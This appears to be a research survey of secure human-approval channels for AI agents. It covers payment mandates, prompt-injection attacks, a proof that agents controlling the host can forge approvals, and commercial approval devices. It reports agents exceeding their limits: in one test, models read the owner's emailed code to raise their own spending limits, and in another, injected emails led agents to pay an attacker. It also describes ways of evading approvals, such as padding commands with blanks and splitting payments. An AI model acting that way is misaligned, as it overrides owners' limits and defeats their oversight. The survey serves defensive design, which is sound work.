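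A window in an ordinary phone app can therefore qualify, although Haupert and Müller showed that malware can rewrite such a window. An agent that controls the user's mouse and keyboard poses a simpler threat, because it might click "approve" even in a window whose code contains no AI. Requiring a fingerprint would prevent that click, but AP2 mentions biometrics only as an example of how to authenticate the user.

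*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, therefore assumes only that the Trusted Surface contains no language models, and lists faithful display as a requirement for each deployment.

### Attacks before the signature

A signature protects a mandate from later changes, but the agent writes the mandate before it is signed, using information from merchants and other outsiders. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early prompt-injection test of AP2, made this point about version 0.1. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) covered a different weakness of that version, the reuse of valid mandates in the wrong context. Version 0.2 added defences against such reuse.

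Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high risk. In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. A merchant's catalogue states that the purchase may require authorisation for up to $80, and the merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies both into the open payment mandate. A second model is supposed to warn the user about such changes, but an update to its instructions has made it too lenient. The Trusted Surface describes the $80 as headroom for the checkout, the user approves, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

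The attack requires several weaknesses at once, and the researchers built the test system themselves. They recommend that the Trusted Surface display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee and reject any limit above the user's own. That last check works only if the surface gets the user's limit from the user, because a manipulated agent can supply $80 as the limit.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied attacks that work without giving the agent an instruction. A merchant adds a factual claim to a product description, for example about stock, and the agent chooses a more expensive product than it otherwise would. This worked in 73.3% of tests with the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The rate was only 1.2% for one of the two models tested from other companies, so the danger depends heavily on the model. Their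 proposed defence compares the cart with the merchant's listing, but this comparison can't detect the attack because the two agree. The defence therefore also asks the user to confirm spending that the original request did not cover.

AP2's designers argue that the rules in the mandates limit the damage from such manipulation even if the agent chooses badly. This is convincing for the shoe sample, where the user approved one exact product. If the mandate had listed ten acceptable pairs, a merchant could have steered the agent to the most expensive one under $200. Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present leaves the rules empty. The user then approves the final cart, so the protection depends on how carefully they read it.

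Other weaknesses lie in the checks themselves. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of permitted steps that violate a security rule. They reported ten new problems in AP2, including these two:

- A function in AP2's software for checking payment mandates compares the final cart only if the programmer supplies the expected value. Without it, the function accepts a payment mandate that refers to a different cart.
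- When a merchant's ID is missing, the software compares the name and website instead. Another merchant with the same name and website in its record then counts as the approved one.

The second problem could easily arise in practice, because AP2's example list of allowed merchants omits the IDs that the specification requires. Jiang and colleagues did not show that either problem affects a live payment service, and other checks might catch it. They reported all their findings to the protocols' developers, who were still investigating or fixing several of them in September 2026.

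### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to turn the user's authorisation into evidence that banks, card networks and merchants can check for themselves. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a chain of credentials. The first contains the user's public key, and the second contains the user's mandate and a hash of the first. If the agent makes the purchase on its own, further credentials refer back to the mandate and show each recipient only the parts it needs.

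According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how participants create and share an authorisation, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it. The result is evidence of the text that someone signed with the user's key, whatever the screen showed, though Kaushik describes it as evidence of "what the user actually approved". Louck and colleagues classify it as a tool for settling disputes after a purchase, not for preventing a bad one.

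On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using them as a starting point to develop specifications for purchases by agents. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group is working on how users delegate tasks to agents and how websites recognise those agents. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

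FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both groups' specifications as still in development. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of AP2. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, and its samples simulated the payment companies. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (October 2026) points out that mandates help only with merchants that accept them. Agents already make many payments by other means. Jiang and colleagues cite more than 75 million transactions in 30 days for x402, a protocol that builds payments into ordinary web requests.

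## What would an isolated confirmation channel for AI agents need?

AP2 leaves each deployment to protect the approval screen, so an agent running on the user's own PC or phone may be able to read, cover or click on that screen. Users therefore need the same isolation from agents that banks sought from malware, along with some protections that malware did not require.

### How an agent differs from malware

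Users install agents on purpose, whereas malware has to get onto the host without their informed consent, and security software tries to remove it. Users also often let agents read their mail and use a browser that is already logged in to their accounts. Agents need to click and type in other programs to do their job, so a defence that blocks all simulated input would also block them. Breckenridge and colleagues report that banks cannot tell the agents their customers authorised from rogue ones, and have begun to block agents or give them read-only access.

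An agent also writes the text that explains its request. If a malicious web page has misled the agent, or it has misunderstood the task, its explanation can still sound reasonable. The agent can ask for confirmation many times a day, and the user expects it to.

The user may also not know what a correct request looks like. In the earlier example, the user chose to send Anna 500 euros and could notice a different amount. But someone who tells an agent to "pay this month's invoices" may first see the amounts and account numbers on the approval screen.

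In tests, agents able to reach the approval channel have approved their own requests.

### Why the user, the host and the service are not enough

In October 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no protocol can solve this problem without a trusted entity outside the agent's control. Their model starts with a human, a platform that hosts the agent, and a service such as a bank. The agent controls the platform completely, and every message between the human and the service passes through it. The human can read a request and answer it, but cannot do cryptography in their head.

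A secure protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if nobody interferes and the human approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding:** the service accepts an approval for an action only if the human saw a request for that action and approved it.

If vk is the verification key that the service stored at enrolment, m an action and π the proof of approval, approval-binding means that

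Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 only if the human approved m

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A service that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is approval-binding. The proof that the three parties cannot have both works like this:

1. Take any complete protocol.
2. The agent writes a small program that plays the human's part in it.
3. Whenever the platform should show the human a message, it gives the message to this program instead, and the program approves.
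4. The service receives exactly what it would have received from a human who approved, because all its messages come through the platform in either case.
5. Since the protocol is complete, the service accepts. The real human never saw a request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

The proof assumes that the human and the service share no secret at the start. They could agree on a PIN at a bank branch, but the branch would then be a trusted entity, and the agent could record the PIN the first time the user typed it on the host.

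### What a trusted device has to prove

The trusted entity is usually a separate device. Breckenridge and colleagues show that adding one is necessary but not sufficient, because the device also needs a protected link on each side:

- **To the human:** either the device can show the human something the agent cannot read, or the human can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
- **To the service:** either the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

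A secure protocol exists if and only if both conditions hold. The first condition allows a device without buttons. The device displays the action with a random code on a screen that the agent cannot read, and the user types the code on the ordinary host. The device signs the action only if it receives the correct code.

Attestation is needed to meet the second condition. Suppose the user connects a new device to the host, and the device sends its public key to the bank. The agent can replace that key with its own. The bank then checks approvals against the agent's key, so the agent can approve actions without using the device's screen. Attestation prevents this because the manufacturer's signature shows that the key came from a genuine device.

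The bank may also need to know whether the owner can copy the key, because an owner who is tired of approving requests, or who wants to blame the agent later, might give the agent a copy.

| Device's key | Honest owner | Owner who wants the agent to approve |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Not secure | Not secure |
| Attestation, but the owner can copy the key | Secure | Not secure |
| Attestation, and the owner cannot copy the key | Secure | Secure |

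Breckenridge and colleagues call the protection in the last row "strong". It matters most when a law or an employer requires human oversight, because the approver may then have a reason to avoid the work. They could still approve without reading, but could not credibly claim that the agent had signed. The proof does not cover someone who builds a machine to press the button.

### Countersign, a prototype on ordinary phones

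To show that existing hardware can meet these conditions, Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign, an approval app for Android and iOS. It works as follows when an agent on a PC asks a bank to pay Anna 500 euros:

1. At enrolment, the phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware and sends the bank the public key with an attestation. On Android, Google also confirms that the app is genuine and that nobody has modified the operating system.
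2. For each payment, the bank sends the details to the app, which displays them. On Android, the app blocks windows that other apps try to draw over it, and checks that its own window is in front. iOS does not let apps draw over one another.
3. The user approves with a fingerprint or face scan, which other software cannot simulate.
4. The phone signs exactly the text on the screen, and the bank checks the signature.

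The core of the service is about 800 lines of code, and the core of each app is about 150. They can be this small because the operating system provides most of the functions they need, which also puts all of Android or iOS in the trusted computing base. An agent using an accessibility service on the same phone could read the approval screen but could not supply the fingerprint.

Countersign's weakest point is its display. Malware like Haupert and Müller's could rewrite the displayed text if it gained control of the operating system. Android provides a fresh integrity report with each approval, but the report cannot show whether an attacker has taken over the system since it last started. On an iPhone, the bank gets no evidence about the state of the operating system. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore want phone makers to provide a confirmation screen drawn by secure hardware, as Android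 Protected Confirmation did. Their prototype also has no procedure for users who lose their phone. Any procedure for replacing a lost phone would have to be as secure as the original enrolment, or the agent could attack that procedure instead.

### Showing the action, not the agent's description

The proof guarantees that the human approved a particular message, but not that the message describes the action well. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) study this problem in *Approve What, Exactly?*. They built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which runs on a separate computer and carries out actions for the agent. The agent can only submit requests.

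In their example, the user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address, but describes the action only as sending the report to the boss. ASU handles the request in six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway a structured command, which includes both addresses, and may add an explanation.
2. The gateway converts the command to a standard ("canonical") form. For example, it writes email addresses in lower case and file paths in full. It rejects any field that it does not recognise.
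3. It calculates a hash of this form.
4. If its rules require approval, it creates a card from the standard form, and the user opens the card on their phone. The title names both recipients.
5. The user's passkey signs a challenge that covers the hash.
6. The gateway carries out the stored action, once. If the agent now submits different details under the same request number, the gateway refuses.

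If Δ is the standard form, id the request number and n a number that never repeats, the challenge is, slightly simplified,

c = H(H(Δ), id, n)

The gateway has to prevent the agent from hiding content inside the fields. In another attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters before a dangerous command to push it off the screen. The card replaces the blanks with a count of them. It also shows the agent's explanation only in a closed box marked as untrusted.

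As with payments approved by passkey, the user has to trust the phone and the gateway's web page to show what the authenticator signs. Kodathala and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, the program that Jiang and colleagues used on AP2. The proof that the user approved the action holds if the page is honest, only the real user can enrol the first passkey, and the user decides from the card instead of the agent's explanation. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

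### What the tests of the card measured

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card with a simulated person who compared each request with the user's task while the agent lied about what it was doing. In a second test, 15 language models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual. Some products already use language models to approve requests.

| Measure | Agent's own description | Card made from the action |
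|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a forged description that succeeded against the simulated person | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that the language models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the language models refused | 0% | 16% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. When the models refused harmless requests, it was mostly because the requests contained dummy text, such as a marker where the report should have been. Without those cases, they would have refused about 2%.

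Neither test used human subjects. The simulated person checked every detail and never got tired, so the 3% is a best case. A second simulated person, who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, let 54% of attacks through even with the new card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The experiments show that the card contains the information needed to detect an attack, but they don't measure how many people would use it.

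Limiting the number of requests helped only partly. The gateway allowed one open request per session and six per minute, and locked the agent out after three refusals. Agents that flooded the simulated approver with requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of tests, because each request was another chance for the approver to make a mistake. The researchers chose the approver's error rate, so the exact figures mean little. But none of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure it limited the number of requests. In four of the eight frameworks where they could test whether an approval was tied to a specific action, someone could change the action after the human had approved it.

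### Did the second device make a difference?

Kodathala and colleagues also displayed the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results matched those from the phone version in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed only because the phone version let approvers allow similar requests in future.

A second device could still be useful. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the host's display, so the card on the host was always accurate. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions were equally good "by construction". A fair test of the second device would have to include an attacker who controlled the operating system and could rewrite the card.

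The comparison shows that a phone cannot make up for a misleading prompt. When the prompt used the agent's own description, 54% of attacks succeeded even though the user approved on a separate phone. A company should therefore fix the prompt text before it buys devices, unless its agents could take over the computers they run on.

### Reading the action from the web page

ASU needs structured commands, but many agents operate ordinary websites by clicking. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues built a browser that works out what a click will do (*The Verifiable Action Card*, 2026). One of their test pages has a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to a thief. Before the click takes effect, the browser reads the recipient and amount from the form behind the button. It displays them in its own frame, where web pages cannot draw, and compares them with the user's instructions. If the user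 approves, the browser checks both again as the form leaves the browser, in case the page has changed them.

Without any confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded. A confirmation that repeated the button's label reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation.

Again the person was simulated and refused whatever the browser marked as high risk, so the 0% measures how well the browser marked the researchers' own 24 scenarios. Irshad and colleagues also assume an uncompromised host and use neither a signature nor a second device, so a bank could not verify the approval. The browser finds the recipient and amount partly from the names of the form's fields, so the card could show neither if a form contained only an order number.

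### A protected key can sign the wrong document

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested agents that could request signatures from a hardware keystore, a device that never releases its keys. They ran the experiments with a software imitation and confirmed that their system also worked with a real chip. Agents that read malicious instructions signed the wrong document in 22% of 72 trials when there were no other checks, and never did so when all the researchers' checks were in place.

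The most reliable check was a hash the user registered before the agent read anything. Suppose a developer has already reviewed a code change and asks an agent only to submit it. The system stores the hash of the approved change and, without asking anyone, refuses to sign anything else. But if the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, the change does not exist yet, so there is no hash to register and a human has to approve the result.

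The researchers also used a language model to check whether each request matched the user's instructions. It blocked a substitute document with an unrelated name in all 60 trials, but blocked none when they renamed the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio therefore do not rely on the model for security. Their system always asks a human if there is no registered hash, but does not limit how often it asks. In the attack tests without a hash, nobody answered the request and the system refused to sign when time ran out, so the tests do not show whether a human would have decided correctly.

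### What people did with better prompts

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each, half of them harmful. Some harmful actions looked harmless on their own. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, but the file contains invoices the user didn't want sent.

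Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence summed up | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

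Exact details helped, but people also needed to know what the agent had done before. The consequence summary, for example, stated that the file came from individual invoices. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was about 8 percentage points lower with the summary, but the plausible range runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher.

Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues made half the requests harmful, whereas most real requests are harmless, and 12 decisions are too few for habituation to develop. People would probably do worse after months of daily use. The summary also has to be correct. In a separate test without people, the software that tracked where files came from detected 89% of 120 violations, so a real screen would sometimes not show the problem.

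### A list of needs

These results extend the five properties of a secure confirmation and add three more:

| Need | What it requires when an agent asks |
|---|---|
| Recognisable prompt | Approvals appear only in a place where the agent cannot draw |
| Unaltered display | Trusted code writes the text from the action itself, without the agent's explanation or clearly apart from it |
| Unforgeable input | The agent can neither give the approval nor reach enrolment, recovery or any weaker fallback |
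| Binding | The service carries out the approved action once, and not a version that the agent supplies afterwards |
| Remote verification | The key has an attestation, and the owner cannot copy it |
| Context | The user sees what they originally allowed and how earlier steps change the effect of this one |
| Limits | The system restricts the number of requests and adds up small actions |
| Recovery | The user can undo a mistake, or at least find out what happened |

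Adding up small actions matters because an agent can split a payment into parts that each fall below the approval limit. Splitting always worked against ASU until Kodathala and colleagues made the gateway track the number and total value of a user's actions over ten minutes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The ability to undo an action is particularly valuable because it does not depend on the user's attention at the moment of approval.

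How much of this fits on a small screen depends on the action. GlobalPlatform's minimum for a trusted phone screen, four lines of 25 characters, is a useful reference size.

### A bank transfer

A payment of 500 euros to Anna fits on such a screen, with one line for the amount and currency, at most two for her account number, and one for her name. The bank already decides whether to carry out the payment, so it can require a signature from an attested device. The agent cannot bypass this requirement unless the bank also accepts a weaker method.

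If the agent took the account number from a forged invoice, the user still needs an independent source to check it against. Only new payees need this check, so the bank could mark first payments on the device. For twenty invoices, the user would have to read twenty screens or approve a total without seeing the account numbers, as with chipTAN batch transfers.

### A file deletion

"Delete /home/anna/old-photos" also fits, but it describes the action less completely. The folder may contain 12,000 files, or a link to a different folder that the user wants to keep. Trusted software would have to resolve the links, count the files and display something like "Delete 12,000 files, 48 GB" with the full path. It would also have to bind the approval to the files it counted, because the agent could move others into the folder while the user is reading.

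There is also no bank to refuse the request, so an agent that can run commands on the PC may be able to delete the files without asking. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that protecting local resources requires an isolated local service. Here, that service would have to control the files so that the agent could not delete them directly.

A recycle bin that the agent cannot empty would be simpler. If the service keeps deleted files for 30 days, it can let the agent delete most things without approval and ask the user only before permanent deletion. The user would see fewer prompts, and a wrong decision would usually take some time to fix but not lose any data.

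### A code deployment

A new version of a website may change thousands of lines of code, too many for a small screen to show. The screen can show the website's name, the version and a hash of the code. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in hexadecimal, which takes three of the four lines. The display would be accurate, but the user, like the managers at Bybit, could not tell from it what they were approving.

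The remedy is to review the code elsewhere and use the device only to confirm that the agent is releasing what someone reviewed. Sambrook and Sovio's registered hash does this without a screen, if the agent does not control the reviewer's computer. People should not have to compare hashes by eye, because they tend to check only the first few characters. If they check eight, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a harmful version that matches those eight, which is feasible on ordinary computers.

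The hash also has to cover the finished program that the website runs. Sambrook and Sovio's system signs the source files and the developer's message, but the finished program may also include components downloaded during the build. The approval should name the destination and expire quickly, so that the agent cannot use an approval for a test server to update the public website, or reuse an old approval to release a version in which someone has since found a flaw.

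## Do the approval devices now sold for AI agents meet those needs?

No approval product offered for AI agents by late 2026 meets all eight needs. Ledger's hardware wallets come closest for cryptocurrency, because they have their own screens and the agent never receives the key. Security keys have no screen, and the common approval apps don't prove to a bank or other service that a genuine device approved the action.

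### Agents that read their owner's codes

Many products still rely on emailed codes. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked cryptocurrency USDC, offers wallets that an agent can operate within spending limits set by the owner. Before it changes a limit, Circle emails the owner a one-time code.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with ten AI models, each with access to the owner's email and a Circle wallet. The task was to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each with a spending limit of 0.01 USDC a day. Each model made 20 attempts, and nine of the ten at least once read the code in the inbox and raised the limit. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised it to 5 USDC a day to pay the 0.03 USDC total, and told the user afterwards. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to raise the limit. It paid what the limit allowed and reported the remaining invoices.

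In another test, the models only had to summarise the inbox while an attacker sent emails that appeared to come from the owner. Five models raised the limit and paid the attacker.

The sums were tiny, so models might be more careful with larger amounts, and the payment task told the agent that it was running "without human supervision". But the code proved only that someone could read the inbox. The researchers informed Circle on 22 September 2026. Circle now warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to that email account, but this helps only owners who follow the warning.

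Approval windows in agent software have a similar weakness, because an agent that can run commands on the host could start a program in advance that answers the prompt. Restricting what the agent can reach often prevents this, as Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge, but the protection is then only as good as those restrictions.

### How Ledger's Agent Stack works

With Ledger's Agent Stack, the owner approves an agent's transactions on a hardware wallet. Ledger previewed this set of open-source tools in June 2026 and launched it on 16 July. An agent can use the command-line tool to read balances by itself. To send money, it prepares a transaction and passes it to the wallet, which displays it and signs only after the owner confirms on the device. Ledger (2026) states that a compromised agent can request a signature but cannot get one without the owner.

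That claim is credible because Ledger's customers already followed the same procedure, with a wallet program on the host instead of an agent. The interface for agents is new, but the protection still comes from the wallet and has the wallet's flaws.

The Agent Intent feature is for agents that run elsewhere, perhaps while the owner is asleep. The owner registers the agent with the wallet, the agent puts proposals in a queue, and the owner approves or rejects them later. Ledger suggests uses such as swapping $200 of USDC into bitcoin every Friday.

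Ledger published a schedule in April in Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026), and has kept to part of it:

| Planned part | Planned for | What Ledger has released |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tools and instructions for coding agents | April to June | Preview in June, launch in July |
| Agent Identity, a hardware-backed identity for each agent | April to June | Still to come at the July launch |
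| Agent Intents | July to September | Available only on enquiry on 1 July; the developer site now explains how to use it |
| Agent Policies, rules for actions that need no approval | July to September | Available only on enquiry on 1 July; business customers can use Ledger's existing policy system |
| Proof of Human, evidence that a real person is behind an agent | October to December | Still to come at the July launch |

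Ledger's developer site describes the tools as "in early development" and provides them without a warranty. It lists Agent Intent, the wallet tool and the coding instructions as the three main features, but not Agent Identity, Agent Policies or Proof of Human.

The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) contrasts Ledger's caution with wallets that let agents act alone within the owner's rules. Agent Policies would bring Ledger closer to those wallets by letting an owner set a limit, such as $500 a day. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys on a server, would then sign anything within that limit. Splitting a payment would not get around the daily limit, but nobody would look at the individual payments.

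### What the owner sees and what the signature proves

The agent cannot change the amount after the owner has approved it, as with any transfer signed on a hardware wallet. Under the guidelines in Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, the first page shows the network and the type of operation, such as "send" or "swap".

Approving a transaction that the wallet can't decode is what Ledger calls blind signing. It argues that two common aids are not enough:

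- **Simulation** predicts how the owner's balance will change but leaves out the context, so a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss.
- **The program's published list of functions** helps the wallet decode the instruction, but a malicious program can publish a misleading list.

Ledger's remedy is Clear Signing, which uses written descriptions of what an operation does. The company announced that in September 2026 its Ethereum app would stop signing one type of structured message from a hash alone. That change closes one route to blind signing, but developers still have to supply good descriptions.

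Even a complete description of the transaction can leave out the reason for it. In another of Ledger's examples, the owner tells the agent to move 20% of their USDC into the cryptocurrency ether if its price falls 10% in a day. The wallet can show the swap, but not whether the price fell. If the agent misread the price, the screen would look the same.

In another Ledger example, this one outside cryptocurrency, an agent finds a direct flight to Lisbon for under $300 and drafts the payment "over Mastercard VI" (apparently Verifiable Intent). Ledger promises that the owner will confirm the exact charge. But a $280 charge would look the same if the flight were on the wrong day, so the owner would also need to see the date and the passenger's name.

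Ledger reports that more than 1,000 agents took part in a private preview, but it cites no outside security test in its announcements. Breckenridge and colleagues assessed the wallets' design but did not attack the Agent Stack.

### A phone that is also a wallet

Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) argues that a phone or laptop that might also run messaging apps, browsers and malware cannot securely sign an important transaction. Ledger has an interest in selling separate devices, but Haupert and Müller's attacks on German banking apps support its argument.

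Three months later, Ledger announced a cross between a wallet and a smartphone that runs a full version of Android, with apps such as WhatsApp and TikTok (Faridi, 2026, *Ledger Atom*). Ledger plans to release it in mid-2027. The device will have to pass the same test, because its security will depend on whether Android can draw on the screen or receive touches while the owner is approving a transaction.

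### A YubiKey for a $500,000 transfer

In March 2026, IBM, Yubico and the login company Auth0 presented a design for approving an agent's most important actions. If an agent requests a transfer of $500,000, for example, the system sends the request to a human approver over a separate channel, and the approver confirms it with a YubiKey.

The YubiKey has no screen, so the approver has to read the request on a phone or computer. As with a payment approved by passkey, the signature covers the amount and the payee only if the server includes them in the challenge, and the server can't verify what the approver's screen displayed.

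The separate channel is useful if it ends on a device that the agent cannot reach. If the approver uses a phone, for example, the agent would have to take over both the phone and its own host to show $5,000 instead of $500,000. But the channel adds little if the approver opens the request on a laptop where the same agent reads their email and operates their browser. The agent also has to have no way to order the transfer except through the server that holds it for approval.

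Yubico has also worked with Delinea, a company that manages access to sensitive accounts, on Role Delegation Tokens. Delegating a role is closer to signing an open AP2 mandate than to approving one transfer, because the person decides before the agent has chosen its actions. The approver needs to see which systems the role covers and when it expires. A YubiKey can't show either, so the approver must again rely on the screen of the phone or computer.

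### Why most devices fail the researchers' test

Breckenridge and colleagues classified the devices by whether a service can rely on an approval when an agent controls the host. "Strong" devices protect the service even if the owner wants to leave approvals to the agent, while "weak" devices do so only if the owner is honest.

| Device or app | Shows the action on a trustworthy screen | Input that software cannot operate | Attested key | Verdict |
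|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a key derived from the recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the owner can copy it | Weak |
| Countersign, the researchers' own app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| World app | Yes, for registered actions | No | Yes, if the service requires it | Neither |
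| Duo's approval app | Yes, under favourable assumptions | Yes, with a fingerprint or face scan | No | Neither |
| App that generates six-digit codes | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | Neither |

In their introduction, Breckenridge and colleagues list hardware wallets among the devices that fall short, but their detailed verdicts are more favourable to Ledger. Each Ledger wallet contains a key that Ledger has signed, which the wallet can use to attest to an app running on it. A purpose-built app could display a bank's request and sign it with a key that never leaves the device. The researchers point out that Ledger's current apps do not do this. Most sign with keys derived from the recovery phrase, so an owner could type the phrase into a program that the agent controls, and nobody could then distinguish the agent's signatures from the owner's.

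This matters less to someone protecting their own coins. They chose the wallet and checked its address on its screen, so the agent can't swap in a different key, and they have no reason to give away the recovery phrase. It matters more to a company that must prove an employee approved a trade. Ledger itself says an audit should record what the screen displayed to the human. An ordinary transaction signature doesn't include that evidence, but a signature from a purpose-built app could. Proof of Human would not fill this gap, because it is meant to show that a unique person is behind an agent, not what that person read.

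YubiKeys also have good attestation and fall short only because they have no screen. The design by IBM, Auth0 and Yubico allows the approver to read the request on a separate phone. If that phone is uncompromised, it becomes the trusted display, and the service would then need evidence about the phone as well as the YubiKey.

Duo's approval app has the opposite problem. Any service can send it a request to approve an arbitrary action, and the app displays the text on the user's phone. But the activation code for setting up the app appears on the host, where an agent could read it and register its own key. Recent Android versions appear to send Duo an attestation, but Duo does not document whether it checks it. A service that trusted Duo to check everything could get strong protection on Android, but it receives only "allow" or "deny", so it would have no proof to show anyone else.

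World verifies that an account belongs to a unique human, usually by scanning their iris, and publishes a software package for approving agents' actions. In the published version, the app displays a summary written by the agent, and the package does not check that the returned proof belongs to the requested action. So an agent could describe a harmless action and obtain approval for a different one. The user confirms with an ordinary tap, which software can simulate.

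Breckenridge and colleagues describe the Talisman as a token that receives the action in the challenge and signs the fields it displays. But Dvořák explained that the token receives only a hash and reads the payment details from the credential ID, which a standard passkey signature doesn't cover. If his account still applies, a bank should ask Wultra how the signature is bound to the text on the screen.

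### Actions other than payments

These devices can display any short text in principle, but their makers mostly document logins and transactions.

A small screen can show a login request in full, but approving it lets an agent take many actions. Ledger's wallets can work as security keys for GitHub, the software registry npm and the password manager 1Password. Ledger's *Security Key* describes this as a direct way to keep a human in the loop, but acknowledges that agents can use a session the owner has already opened. An agent in an open GitHub session could therefore delete a project without the owner touching the wallet again, unless GitHub required it.

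SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) mentions that Ledger's wallets can encrypt an agent's secrets, such as access keys for online services. This protects a key stored on a stolen laptop, but once the owner decrypts the key for an agent, the agent can copy it, and the wallet cannot show where it goes next.

Confirming file deletions and code releases on an approval device would require a purpose-built app and a service that refuses to act without the app's signature. Ledger's examples for Agent Intent include neither.

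A change to an agent's spending limits would be the easiest to add. In the Circle experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 requested limits of 1 USDC per transaction, 5 per day, 20 per week and 50 per month. These limits would fit on the smallest screen that GlobalPlatform allows for a trusted phone prompt. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend that Circle require this kind of approval for limit changes. Circle would have to reject any change the device hasn't signed, because an agent could still use the emailed code if Circle kept it as a fallback.
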